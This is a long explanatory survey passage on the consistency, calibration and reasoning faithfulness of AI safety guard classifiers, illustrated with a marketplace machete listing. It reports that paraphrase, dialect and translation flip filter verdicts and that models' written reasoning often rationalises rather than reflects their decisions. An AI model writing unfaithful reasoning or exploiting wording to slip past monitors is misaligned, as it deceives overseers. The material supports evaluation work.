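F1 scores fell by 12 to 14 points when only the dialogue changed language, so many verdicts must have changed, although the exact number can't be calculated from F1. Bad translations probably caused some of the drop. An automatic scorer was used to remove the worst ones, but native speakers checked only 20 items in each of four languages. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard did worse than the smaller one in every condition.

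Translating only the policy can also change verdicts. In Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* (2026), GPT-5-nano gave different verdicts on 10% to 21% of answers when the policy was in Farsi instead of English, though those figures include run-to-run variation.

Rewording within English seems to matter less for general models. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards that check AI agents' actions. Rewording the user's request in English raised general models' flip rates by at most 1.4 points over a control that changed only the spacing, while translation had a larger effect.

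High agreement can be misleading when nearly every verdict is the same. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six general models judge chatbot answers in English and in five translations. On answers about regulated matters such as finance, one judge, Command-A, gave matching safety verdicts 98.7% of the time. But its Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does, was only 0.09. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts matched less often (80%), but its alpha was higher (0.58) because its verdicts were more mixed. The researchers also restyled the English answers in ten ways. Some changes made the endorsement of the advice stronger or weaker, which could legitimately change whether financial advice is safe.

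*Know Thy Judge* (2025) controls better for changes of format. Its researchers had a language model recast answers as bullet points, news reports or stories, then asked people to label the new versions. These labels matched the original ones at least 99% of the time, but the safety judges' error rates still changed, falling with bullet points and rising with stories. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), general models judged which of two answers was safer. Adding an apology to one answer shifted the choices of nine of the 11 models by more than two percentage points, and those of several by more than ten.

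Changing the dialect of prompts has made one fixed-category filter flag more harmless prompts and another catch fewer harmful ones. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to rewrite image-generation prompts in five English dialects. The NSFW-T filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in Standard American English and 43.8% of the same prompts in Chicano English. OpenAI's Moderation API caught 30.0% of harmful prompts in the standard version and 25.4% in Jamaican English. Random typos that disturbed the text about as much did not have the same effect, so the filters were responding to something specific to the dialects.

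Mixing languages in a post can also change the moderation decision. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) gave a hate-speech classifier 3,017 texts in English and in a blend of Tamil and English. The system could allow a text, flag it or send it to a moderator. Its action differed between the two versions for 26.5% of the texts, and the share sent to a moderator rose from 13.8% in English to 29.7% in the blend. The classifier had learned to recognise hate speech only from English examples, so a policy-reading classifier might do better.

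### Training a guard on paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos also tried to make their guards more consistent. The training takes a response and its paraphrases, has the guard score them all, and combines the scores into one target, p̂. It then adjusts the guard to reduce the average distance from the target,

loss = (1/n) Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂|,

where pᵢ is the score of paraphrase i. The procedure needs no human labels, because the target comes from the guard's own scores. It changes only a small set of added weights, so one graphics chip is enough.

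The choice of target mattered a great deal. Suppose a guard gives five wordings of the machete post invented safety scores of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.95. Three wordings count as violations, but the mean is 0.56, so using it as the target would train the guard to allow all five. Something like this seems to have happened in the experiment. With the mean as the target, scores drifted upwards until some guards no longer confidently classified anything as unsafe. Flips became rare, but the guards had moved towards the trivial consistency of approving everything, and accuracy fell by a relative 0.7% for the larger models and 1.3% for the smaller ones. Using the median also reduced accuracy.

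The researchers' alternative is a "skew-aware" target. It converts the scores to log-odds and measures how lopsided they are from the quartiles Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃:

skewness = (Q₁ + Q₃ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁).

- If a few scores are much higher than the rest, the target is low, such as the 25th percentile.
- If a few scores are much lower than the rest, the target is high, such as the 75th percentile.
- If the scores are roughly symmetric, the target is slightly below the middle, such as the 40th percentile.

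The five machete scores have a skewness of 0.79, so the target is the 25th percentile, 0.35, and the guard learns to treat every wording as a violation. In effect, training moves the outliers toward the main cluster. The calculation does not take into account whether the marketplace's rule allows the machete, so if the main cluster is wrong, training spreads the mistake to wordings that the guard had judged correctly.

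### Steadier scores, but not always steadier verdicts

The next table shows each guard before and after skew-aware training. Accuracy comes from BeaverTails, a set of chatbot responses with human safety labels.

| Guard model | Average of the three bands' flip rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
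| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

Pinneri and Louizos report that training cut variability by about 58% and raised accuracy by about 2.5%, a relative gain that amounts to an average of 1.6 percentage points. The 58% figure matches the fall in the average flip rate, but that average gives the few flagged responses far more weight than their number warrants. The results differ when the responses are divided by the guard's verdict on the original.

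| Guard model | Flipped, original judged unsafe | Flipped, original judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.54% → 1.59% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.29% → 2.90% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.48% → 2.33% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.28% → 3.63% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.09% → 1.78% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.84% → 3.56% |

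After training, flips became rarer among flagged responses for every guard, but more common among approved responses for five of the six. Since the guards approved nearly everything, the total number of responses with a flip probably rose for those five. Judging from its percentages, Llama Guard 1B flagged 39 responses before training and 87 after. If there were 1,500 responses, the number with at least one flip rose from about 50 to about 73.

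This can happen even though the scores within each set of paraphrases moved closer together. A cautious target pulls a whole set down towards 0.5, where even a narrow spread can put scores on both sides of the threshold. The guards also seem to have become stricter, which may account for some of the gain in accuracy.

Pinneri and Louizos then restyled the responses as Shakespearean English, legalese, melodrama and pirate talk, none of which had appeared in training. Training reduced flips among confidently unsafe responses for all six guards, but increased them among confidently safe responses for three: from 6.5% to 10.0% for Llama Guard 8B, from 13.3% to 17.0% for Llama Guard 1B, and from 18.9% to 26.9% for Granite Guardian 8B. The untrained guards' results suggest that unusual prose in general may make verdicts less consistent. Before training, Granite Guardian 2B flipped on under 1% of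 confidently safe responses after ordinary paraphrasing, but on 49% after restyling.

### Calibration

A guard is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. For example, of the posts it gives a 0.8 probability of being safe, about 80% should be safe. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts items into bins by score, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of items in each bin.

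Consistency training improved calibration for four guards, most of all for Llama Guard 1B, whose calibration error fell from 0.283 to 0.185. It worsened calibration for both Granite models, which had been the best calibrated, and nearly doubled the 2B version's error, from 0.047 to 0.089.

Pinneri and Louizos say the link between calibration and consistency runs in both directions, because recalibrating a guard also lowered its flip rates within the bands. The average of the band flip rates fell from 36.1% to 21.1%, but only because responses moved from one band to another. The recalibration method, temperature scaling, divides every score's log-odds by a constant. With a constant of 5, the scores of the two refusals change from 0.98 and 0.41 to 0.69 and 0.48, so the verdicts still differ. The researchers acknowledge that the method can't change any verdict at a threshold of 0.5.

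Scores can still help an operator find posts whose verdicts are likely to flip. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) tested this on a model that answers questions about medical images. Setting aside the most uncertain fifth of its answers cut the flip rate among the rest from 12.1% to 5.7%, and the error rate from 8.6% to 3.3%. A marketplace could likewise send posts with middling scores to a moderator. This would work less well for a classifier that reasons before it answers, since few of its final scores are middling.

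## Whether the written reasoning explains the verdict

A classifier that reasons before it answers writes a paragraph that appears to explain its verdict. An operator could use that paragraph to check the verdict, find a flaw in the policy or notice that an irrelevant phrase affected the verdict. This works only if the paragraph reflects what determined the verdict, and an operator can't tell whether it does just by reading it.

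### Four properties of an explanation

Suppose the marketplace finally settles the machete question by adding "gardening includes clearing brush" to its weapons rule. The classifier returns "no violation" and writes: "A machete can be a weapon, but the seller offers it for clearing brush. The policy counts that as gardening, so the exception applies." Reasoning like this can have four properties:

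- It is convincing if readers find it plausible.
- It is correct if it applies the policy properly to the facts of the post.
- It entails the verdict if anyone who accepted it would have to reach the same verdict.
- It is faithful if it reflects what determined the verdict.

The reasoning about the machete is convincing and correct, and it entails "no violation", but it may not explain the verdict. Suppose an engineer changes "great for clearing brush" to "great for home defence", and the classifier still returns "no violation". She then restores the original text, changes "my father's machete" to "a machete", and gets "violation". The original verdict depended on the mention of the father, perhaps because family heirlooms seldom appeared among the violations in the classifier's training data. The written reasoning is unfaithful because it omits that detail.

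Faithful reasoning can also be wrong. If the classifier had written "family heirlooms are exempt", its reasoning would have misstated the rule, but the marketplace would have known what to fix.

### Evidence from language models in general

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues slipped cues into multiple-choice prompts, for example by suggesting a wrong answer. According to Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, the cues changed models' answers without any matching change in the written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues proposed four tests of faithfulness the same year:

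- Ask for the answer without reasoning, and check whether it is the same.
- Insert a mistake into the reasoning, and check whether the answer changes.
- Paraphrase the reasoning, and check whether the answer stays the same.
- Replace the reasoning with meaningless filler, and check whether the answer survives.

Mehta compared four recent models' answers to 100 school mathematics problems with and without reasoning. Reasoning changed the answer in 54% of cases for GPT-5.2, 44% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26% for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures are unreliable. Mehta scores the reasoning as unfaithful when the two answers match, although a model might reach the right answer either by reasoning or directly. Claude's figure also rose to 89% when Mehta sampled five solutions per problem instead of one. Each solution came from the same prompt and settings, so the average should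 have stayed about the same, and the increase probably reflects a measurement problem.

*Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with hints in the prompt. gpt-oss-120b, the base model of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, scored 84.9% for faithfulness, and Seed-1.6-Flash scored 39.7%. Two methods of grading the reasoning gave results 12.9 points apart, so these scores depend on the method used.

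Other researchers use a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's final answer from its internal activations. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with a second language model that read the reasoning as it appeared. On general-knowledge questions, the probe could predict the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b almost from the start, long before the text revealed them. On the difficult science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the probe's accuracy began near chance and, for DeepSeek-R1, improved at about the same rate as the second model's. For gpt-oss-120b, the mismatch between the two rates was about half as large as on the easier questions. This suggests that DeepSeek-R1 worked out the hard answers as it wrote, and that gpt-oss-120b did so to a lesser extent.

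*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found that 32% to 67% of reasoning tokens came after the model last changed its answer, even on hard benchmarks. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) report that models often switch from temporary guesses to a stable answer in a single step. Stopping at that step shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

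But a model can settle on its answer late in its reasoning. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) cut models' reasoning at each tenth of its length and sampled 16 continuations from every cut. On the typical problem, gpt-oss-20b was 80% of the way through its reasoning before nine in ten continuations led to the same answer. The problems were puzzles with several valid solutions, which may keep a model undecided for longer than a typical moderation task would.

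Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models on yes-or-no tasks closer to moderation, including judging whether a social interaction was acceptable. They probed each model just before it began to reason and scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" item above a random "no" item. On social acceptability, every probe scored at least 0.99, and reasoning made four of the five models slightly less accurate. On logical deduction, the probes scored 0.69 to 0.88, and reasoning raised the accuracy of the largest model, Gemma 2 9B, from 65% to 90%.

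Cox and colleagues then pushed the models' activations towards the opposite answer. Many answers flipped, and the reasoning often changed to fit. One model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball, which supported its new answer. Other models stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, saw similar rationalising when they flipped models' decisions about whether to use a tool. When Cox and colleagues tried the technique on one model trained to reason, few answers flipped, so it seems to have less effect on such models.

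### Two studies of guard models

Na (2026) argues in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* that a guard model's reasoning mostly justifies a verdict the model has already reached. Na studied small fixed-category guards built with the training data of GuardReasoner, a family of guards that always reason. Resampling the reasoning and taking a majority vote changed the verdict on 5.08% of inputs. Na also trained a probe on the model's internal state at the verdict. The probe's average confidence that the content was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the end.

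Na also trained the same base models twice on 127,465 examples, once to write reasoning before the verdict and once to give only the verdict.

| Base model | F1 with reasoning | F1 without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 72.97 | 80.02 |

The Llama scores are effectively equal. Na treats the T5 result with caution because that type of model may have trouble generating long text before the verdict. LeanGuard, which Na recommends, has 395 million parameters and writes no reasoning. It scored 82.90 with about a hundredth of the computation of a reasoning guard.

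A second study, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), tested GuardReasoner-VL-3B, which screens text and images. Na sampled the model's reasoning five times per item and compared the verdicts in pairs, which amounts to measuring jitter under random sampling. Jitter was 2.5% for text and 7.8% for images. The correlation between reasoning length and verdict correctness was −0.03.

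ResponseGuard, Na's alternative without reasoning, scored slightly higher than the reasoning guard on chatbot responses (an F1 score of 77.31, against 76.56) and lower on user prompts (75.91, against 78.71). It returned a verdict in 68 milliseconds, while the reasoning guard took about ten seconds. The two guards differ in their base models and training, and Na acknowledges that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

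### Why stable verdicts are weak evidence

Na infers from the 5.08% that the reasoning seldom changes the verdict the model would have given without it. But resampling compares one piece of reasoning with another, so it can't measure how often the verdict would differ with no reasoning at all. A student who works out 17 × 24 on paper might get 408 every time because the working is reliable, yet be unable to do it without the paper.

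The same can happen with posts. The verdicts in this table are invented, and the classifier uses the marketplace's original rule.

| Post | Verdict without reasoning | Ten runs with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| "Combat dagger, never used" | Violation | 10 violations |
| "Kitchen set: two paring knives and a combat dagger" | No violation | 10 violations |
| "Selling my father's machete, great for clearing brush" | No violation | 6 violations, 4 not |

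Resampling would produce no flips for the dagger or the kitchen set, even though the reasoning affected only the kitchen set verdict. It reversed that verdict every time by accounting for items in the box that the exception doesn't cover.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) compared how chat models decided whether to refuse the same requests with reasoning turned on and off. Turning reasoning on flipped the usual outcome for up to 30% of prompts, far more than Na's resampling figures. Each model got better either at refusing harmful requests or at answering harmless ones, but not at both, so the changes weren't clearly improvements.

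Na's comparison of models trained with and without reasoning comes closer to this test, but it reports only overall scores, which can hide disagreements on individual items. It also can't show what reasoning does in a guard that has learned to rely on it. It does show that a model can score well on these benchmarks without reasoning, which is useful to anyone choosing a fixed-category guard.

Easy items would produce the same pattern. If a request plainly asks for help with a crime, any reasonable line of thought ends in "harmful", so resampling can't change much. Na recognises that the benchmarks may not be hard enough for reasoning to help. The near-zero correlation with length is also ambiguous, because models may write more about harder items. The extra difficulty could then cancel out any benefit from the extra reasoning.

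The probe's steady reading doesn't prove that the verdict was final either. An average can stay at 0.67 while individual items move in opposite directions, and the probe may partly detect the subject of a post, which doesn't change as the model reasons. Cox and colleagues have the best evidence that reasoning can overturn an early leaning. On questions about anachronisms, their probes predicted the answer almost perfectly before any reasoning, but replacing the reasoning with a misleading version flipped more than half of the correct answers for every model. Deleting the reasoning flipped at most 20% in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models could usually answer without it.

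Most importantly, these guards had 1 to 3 billion parameters and harm categories that never changed. A model can learn such categories well enough to recognise a violation at once. A policy-reading classifier may have to apply a rule it has never seen, and there the evidence favours reasoning. *LPG* found that Qwen3-4B followed the removal of a rule more often when it reasoned, and Feng and colleagues report that reasoning improves AdaGuard's verdicts on net. Na expects the same for policies that take several steps to apply. But better verdicts don't prove that the written reasoning is faithful, because a model could benefit from writing at length and still leave out the phrase that decided its verdict.

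### Reasoning that contradicts its own verdict

Sometimes the reasoning clearly doesn't explain the verdict, because the two conflict. In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two such failures. In under-enforcement, the classifier identifies harm in its reasoning but labels the content "safe". In over-enforcement, it finds the content acceptable in its reasoning but labels it "unsafe". In the machete case, the classifier might conclude that clearing brush is gardening and still output "violation".

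How often this happens depends on the task. *BEAVER* (2025) tested two reasoning models on ten prompts per task, sampling 50 pieces of reasoning for each prompt. When the reasoning contained a decision to refuse a toxic request, the answer was still risky in only 5.8% and 3.0% of cases for the two models, respectively. When it contained a draft of secure code, the final answer carried a risk of insecure code in 22% and 49% of cases. A one-word verdict is more like a refusal than a program, so the lower figures are probably the better guide for classifiers.

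Wang and colleagues use a language model to grade each case on two scores from 1 to 10. "Policy grounding" measures whether the reasoning applies the policy correctly, and "decision entailment" measures whether the verdict follows from the reasoning. They combine them as

consistency = λ × grounding + (1 − λ) × entailment,

where λ sets the weight of each. Reasoning that contradicts the label gets 1 to 3 for entailment, and the grader deducts two points for each type of harm that the reasoning misses.

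They use these scores to train a guard in two stages. First, DeepSeek-R1 receives the safety policy, an item and its correct label, and writes reasoning to support the label. The researchers discard examples with low consistency and train a smaller model on the rest. Second, they identify the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that matter most for writing the reasoning and for choosing the label. They then train the model further to bring the activity of both groups closer to the pattern found in highly consistent examples.

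The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with scores for user prompts before the slash and scores for chatbot responses after it.

| Version | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.9 / 68.1 | 8.02 / 8.42 |
| Filtered reasoning only | 81.1 / 80.8 | 9.11 / 9.09 |
| Attention-head training only | 75.9 / 77.9 | 9.13 / 9.30 |
| Both (ConsisGuard) | 81.6 / 81.7 | 9.39 / 9.41 |

ConsisGuard's F1 scores are less than a point above those of GuardReasoner-8B. Wang and colleagues also report that under-enforcement and over-enforcement became rarer, so training can make labels agree with the reasoning more often.

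The evidence for the attention-head stage is weaker. The stage raised consistency by about 0.3 points, but this could be noise in the grading, because the untrained model's consistency on prompts is 8.02 in one of the paper's comparisons and 8.39 in another, with identical F1 scores. DPO, a standard method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, produced higher consistency than ConsisGuard (9.65 against 9.36 on prompts) but a slightly lower F1, so consistency can evidently improve without a matching gain in accuracy.

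Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their graders may be biased and that more human checking would help. A more serious limitation is that both scores come from reading text, which can show that the reasoning is correct and entails the verdict, but not that it caused the verdict. The training might encourage unfaithful reasoning, because DeepSeek-R1 receives the label before it writes the reasoning, and the smaller model learns to imitate that reasoning. ConsisGuard also used a single safety policy with 25 risk categories, so its scores don't show whether its reasoning would follow a policy that an operator had just rewritten.

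### Arguing for both verdicts

In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) criticise earlier guards for learning to justify a label chosen in advance. Their guard, ARBITER, writes the best case that a prompt is safe and the best case that it is unsafe. It then compares the two in a short deliberation, picks the stronger one and gives a label. For unsafe prompts, it also lists the exact words it treats as evidence. The base model, Llama-3.1-8B, generates its own training examples of the arguments and the deliberation without being given the label.

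The argument for a safe verdict on the machete might be that people use it to clear brush, and the argument for an unsafe verdict might be that it is a large blade capable of killing. Both would sound reasonable, so a convincing paragraph proves little about the verdict it supports.

The researchers also changed how training weights each part of the output. Ordinary training gives every token equal weight, so a long deliberation can outweigh the single word that states the label. Their method averages the error separately for the reasoning, the winner, the label, the evidence and the formatting, and gives the label and the evidence the most weight. This table shows F1 scores for guards trained on the AEGIS 2.0 dataset.

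| Training | AEGIS 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, ordinary weights | 83.9 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
| Two-sided reasoning, ordinary weights | 77.8 | 81.6 | 68.6 |
| Two-sided reasoning, new weights | 87.1 | 84.4 | 71.9 |

The researchers repeated the experiment with two other training sets, for nine comparisons in all. With ordinary weights, two-sided reasoning lowered the F1 score in eight of the nine. With the new weights, it beat the guard without reasoning in eight. They didn't train a guard without reasoning with the new weights, so the gain could come from the weighting alone. The results with ordinary weights fit Na's finding that training a fixed-category guard to reason doesn't help by itself.

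Because ARBITER lists the phrases it cites as evidence, Islam and colleagues could test whether those phrases caused its verdicts. They took prompts that ARBITER had correctly called unsafe, deleted the cited phrases, and ran it again. On AEGIS 2.0, the average probability of "unsafe" fell from 0.99 to 0.54 after they deleted the first cited phrase, and to 0.19 after they deleted all of them. When they trained and tested the guard on WildGuardMix, deleting every cited phrase lowered the probability only to 0.56.

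The cited words clearly affect the verdict. However, the researchers didn't delete other words of similar length for comparison, and removing the harmful part of a request usually makes it harmless. Any accurate guard would change its verdict if somebody deleted "combat dagger" from a listing. The test also doesn't show whether the deliberation influenced the verdict.

Two human annotators read the reasoning for 200 prompts and found that the deliberation agreed with the final label in only about 85% of them. Each deliberation had a budget of only 40 tokens, so some of the mismatches may be deliberations that didn't choose a side. The named winner matched the label 99.5% of the time, so the mismatch usually arises between the deliberation and the choice of winner.

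ARBITER's deliberation agreed with the correct label about 80% of the time, while its final labels were right about 86% of the time, judging from its error rates on the full test set. It therefore sometimes gave the right verdict when its deliberation hadn't reached that verdict, so something other than the deliberation's stated conclusion determined the label.

### Steadier verdicts can mean weaker explanations

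If the reasoning never affects the verdict, random variation in the reasoning can't cause jitter. But then the reasoning doesn't explain the verdict either. Let r be the chance that the classifier returns "violation" after one particular piece of reasoning, and let p be the average of r over all the reasoning it might write for that post. The chance that two runs disagree has two parts:

2p(1 − p) = 2 × average of r(1 − r) + 2 × variance of r.

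The r(1 − r) term measures the randomness left in the label once the reasoning is complete, and the variance term measures how much of the label's variation comes from differences in the reasoning. Na found that 99.8% of GuardReasoner-VL-3B's scores were at 0 or 1, which makes r(1 − r) almost zero. Nearly all of the variation in that guard's labels must therefore have come from its reasoning.

The words the classifier happens to write also determine its verdict on the machete under the original rule if 60% of the possible reasoning makes "violation" certain and 40% makes "no violation" certain. The variance is then 0.24, and twice that is the entire 48% chance that two runs disagree. A seller who reads one of these explanations won't learn that another run could have explained the opposite verdict just as firmly.

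Repeated samples of the reasoning can still reveal a disagreement that a single explanation would hide. If the runs that end in "violation" all treat clearing brush as land clearance, and the others all treat it as gardening, the marketplace has found the word it needs to define.

An operator can sometimes have both stable verdicts and reasoning that explains them. In the kitchen-set example, the reasoning changed the verdict and reached the same conclusion every time, because the rule and the facts allowed only one. Clearer definitions should make this true of more posts. Training a classifier to give the same label whatever it has written would also reduce jitter, but the written reasoning would no longer explain the label.

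### Tests an operator can run

In the simplest test, the operator removes any sentence that states the verdict from the reasoning, gives moderators the remaining text with the policy and the post, and asks which verdict follows. A mismatch with the classifier's label reveals under-enforcement or over-enforcement. The test needs no access to the model's internals and doesn't rely on a model as the grader, but it can't show what caused the verdict.

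The operator can test whether the stated reason caused the verdict by editing the fact given as decisive in the reasoning and, separately, a fact the reasoning doesn't mention. The table gives invented results for the machete post after the marketplace added its definition of gardening. Each version of the post goes through the classifier 20 times.

| Version of the post | Flags if the explanation is accurate | Flags if it is not |
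|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 2 |
| "Clearing brush" becomes "home defence" | 18 | 3 |
| "My father's machete" becomes "a machete" | 3 | 16 |

Each version should be run repeatedly because a single changed verdict could be random variation. With 20 runs, the margin of error on a flag rate near 50% is about 22 percentage points, so the test detects only large effects. The operator should also try several wordings of each edit, since a paraphrase alone can change a verdict. Because the classifier writes new reasoning for every version, the test shows whether the cited fact matters to the system as a whole, but not whether the written sentence about that fact affected the verdict.

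To address that question, an operator can run the classifier without reasoning, compare its verdicts item by item with those from normal runs, and subtract the jitter from the rate of change. *Many Solutions, One Answer* did something similar with several models, including gpt-oss-20b, by closing the reasoning channel and supplying the start of the answer. A marketplace that hosts gpt-oss-safeguard could try the same technique. A high rate of change would show that reasoning matters, but some of the change might come from using the model in a format its developers didn't train it for.

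The operator could also alter the reasoning, for example by changing "the policy counts that as gardening" to "the policy does not count that as gardening", and let the model finish. The operator would need to remove the concluding sentence first, because *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that models given a completed piece of reasoning tend to copy the stated answer and ignore the steps. Even without that sentence, a changed verdict would show only that the text can influence the verdict. Cox and colleagues found that models often followed misleading reasoning on questions they could answer without any reasoning.

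Finally, an operator can look for influences that the reasoning leaves out. Weng and colleagues found that adding a version number and a review date to a policy made some judges stricter. A marketplace could add such a note to its weapons rule, collect the posts that consistently change from "no violation" to "violation", and check whether the reasoning ever mentions the note. It should save the full reasoning as well as the short rationale in the output, because in *Lie to Me* the models' final answers contained less than a third of the available evidence that a hint had influenced them.

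## Similar cases, different verdicts, and fairness to users

An operator can test consistency by running the classifier again on the same post or on a reworded version, but users compare their posts with other people's. A seller whose machete listing was removed may find a nearly identical listing still on the site and feel cheated. Whether the seller is right depends on how the two listings differ and why they got different verdicts.

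### The argument from like cases

The complaint appeals to an old principle, that justice means treating like cases alike. Applied to moderation, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Two posts are alike under a policy if they differ only in ways that don't matter under that policy.
2. An operator that enforces a policy on everyone owes like posts the same verdict.
3. An inconsistent classifier sometimes gives like posts different verdicts.
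4. Therefore, an operator that relies on such a classifier sometimes wrongs a user, namely the one whose post gets the worse verdict.

The evidence for premise 3 is strong, since rewording a policy or a post can flip verdicts even on clear cases. Premise 1 is complicated because any two posts are alike in some ways and different in others. According to *Hart on the role of justice in the concept of law* (2022), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart dealt with this by giving formal justice two elements: the instruction to treat like cases alike and different cases differently, and legal criteria for what counts as alike. On the marketplace, the policy supplies the criteria, so the argument can't show that a policy is bad. A classifier that consistently enforced a silly policy, such as a ban on selling machetes on Tuesdays, would still treat like cases alike.

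Premise 2 is the most contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints from non-comparative ones. "My listing broke no rule" is non-comparative, because it would be just as strong if there were no other sellers. It fits the traditional idea, discussed in the encyclopedia's entry on justice, that each person should get their due. "You left hers up" is comparative. When a verdict is plainly wrong, the non-comparative complaint is enough and the comparison adds little. But the machete post is a borderline case under the marketplace's original rule, so its seller can't show that either verdict is wrong and may have only the comparative complaint.

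Premise 2 requires the two verdicts to match, but it doesn't require operators to repeat their mistakes, as one objection supposes. *Foolish Consistency*, an article on whether courts should follow precedent, opens with a passage in which Thomas Hobbes denies that a judge's error binds that judge or any other. Likewise, if the classifier wrongly let one combat dagger through, the next dagger seller can't demand the same mistake, but the marketplace can still make the verdicts match by taking down the first dagger. Unlike courts, which can rarely reopen every old case, a platform can rerun its classifier on old posts.

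### Three pairs of machete listings

These pairs show what is and isn't wrong according to the argument. The marketplace is assumed to count clearing brush as gardening and, in the last pair only, to ban blades longer than 45 cm.

| One listing | The other listing | Should the verdicts differ? |
|---|---|---|
| "Selling my father's machete, great for clearing brush" | "Selling my father's machete, great for home defence" | Yes, because the exception depends on the tool's use |
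| "Selling my father's machete, great for clearing brush" | "Selling my uncle's machete, great for clearing brush" | No, because the rule has nothing to do with relatives |
| "Machete for clearing brush, 45 cm blade" | "Machete for clearing brush, 46 cm blade" | Yes, because the limit lies between them |

The brush and home-defence listings have nearly identical wording but differ in a way that matters, so it would be wrong to give them the same verdict. The seller who loses the home-defence listing can be given a reason that would apply to anyone.

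*Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tests for that fault with minimal pairs, texts that differ only in the feature that should change the label. Its 416 items mix Hindi and English and contain misogynistic language that the writer uses, quotes or condemns. A model gets credit for a pair only if it labels both texts correctly. Simple classifiers scored 0.68 to 0.93 on individual items but no more than 0.82 on pairs. A frontier language model got everything right, but it had also written the benchmark, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would label posts by real people.

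The father and uncle listings are similar cases, and nothing in the policy would justify different verdicts on them. The same is true of two identical posts that appear in different surroundings. To save money, operators can put many posts into one prompt and ask for a verdict on each. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested how this affects the verdicts of five small general models. They gave each model 2,000 social-media comments to check for harm and 2,000 short exam answers to grade, in random batches of 25. Reshuffling the batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions, at least 6.5 percentage points more than trivial changes such as renaming the items' labels did. Accuracy barely changed. For four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, reshuffling changed 6% to 15% of decisions.

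So a machete listing might be removed because it shared a prompt with combat knives. Taking a majority vote over nine orderings of each batch still left more than half of the flips. Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one at a time and storing the model's processing of the shared instructions, which recovers most of the savings from batching.

### Why a sharp line must split some neighbours

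The 45 cm and 46 cm listings are almost the same, and the seller of the longer machete may feel as badly treated as the uncle's nephew. But if the marketplace allows a 10 cm blade and bans an 80 cm one, and there is a listing for every centimetre in between, at least one pair of neighbouring listings must get different verdicts. Otherwise every listing would get the same verdict as the 10 cm one. Moving the limit to 50 cm would only give the seller of a 51 cm machete the same complaint.

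The marketplace could have chosen another limit, but it chose this one in advance, published it and applied it to everybody, so the seller has a reason they can check. A classifier is therefore not at fault merely for splitting a pair of neighbouring cases. It should be judged by how many pairs it splits and where. In this invented table, V stands for violation, N for no violation, and errors are in bold.

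| Blade | Correct verdict | Classifier C | Classifier D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 cm | N | N | N |
| 44 cm | N | N | **V** |
| 45 cm | N | N | N |
| 46 cm | V | **N** | V |
| 47 cm | V | V | V |
| 48 cm | V | V | V |

Each classifier makes one mistake. Classifier C gives different verdicts to only one pair of neighbouring lengths, the minimum for any length limit, but its cutoff is a centimetre too high. Classifier D gives different verdicts to three pairs, and the seller with the 44 cm blade loses a listing while a longer blade stays up, which no length limit could justify.

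A classifier with a score threshold of 0.5 will also give different verdicts to two listings that score 0.49 and 0.51. That is defensible if the scores differ because the blades differ in length. If they differ because one seller wrote "cutting" and the other wrote "clearing", the listings are like cases, just as the father's and uncle's machetes are.

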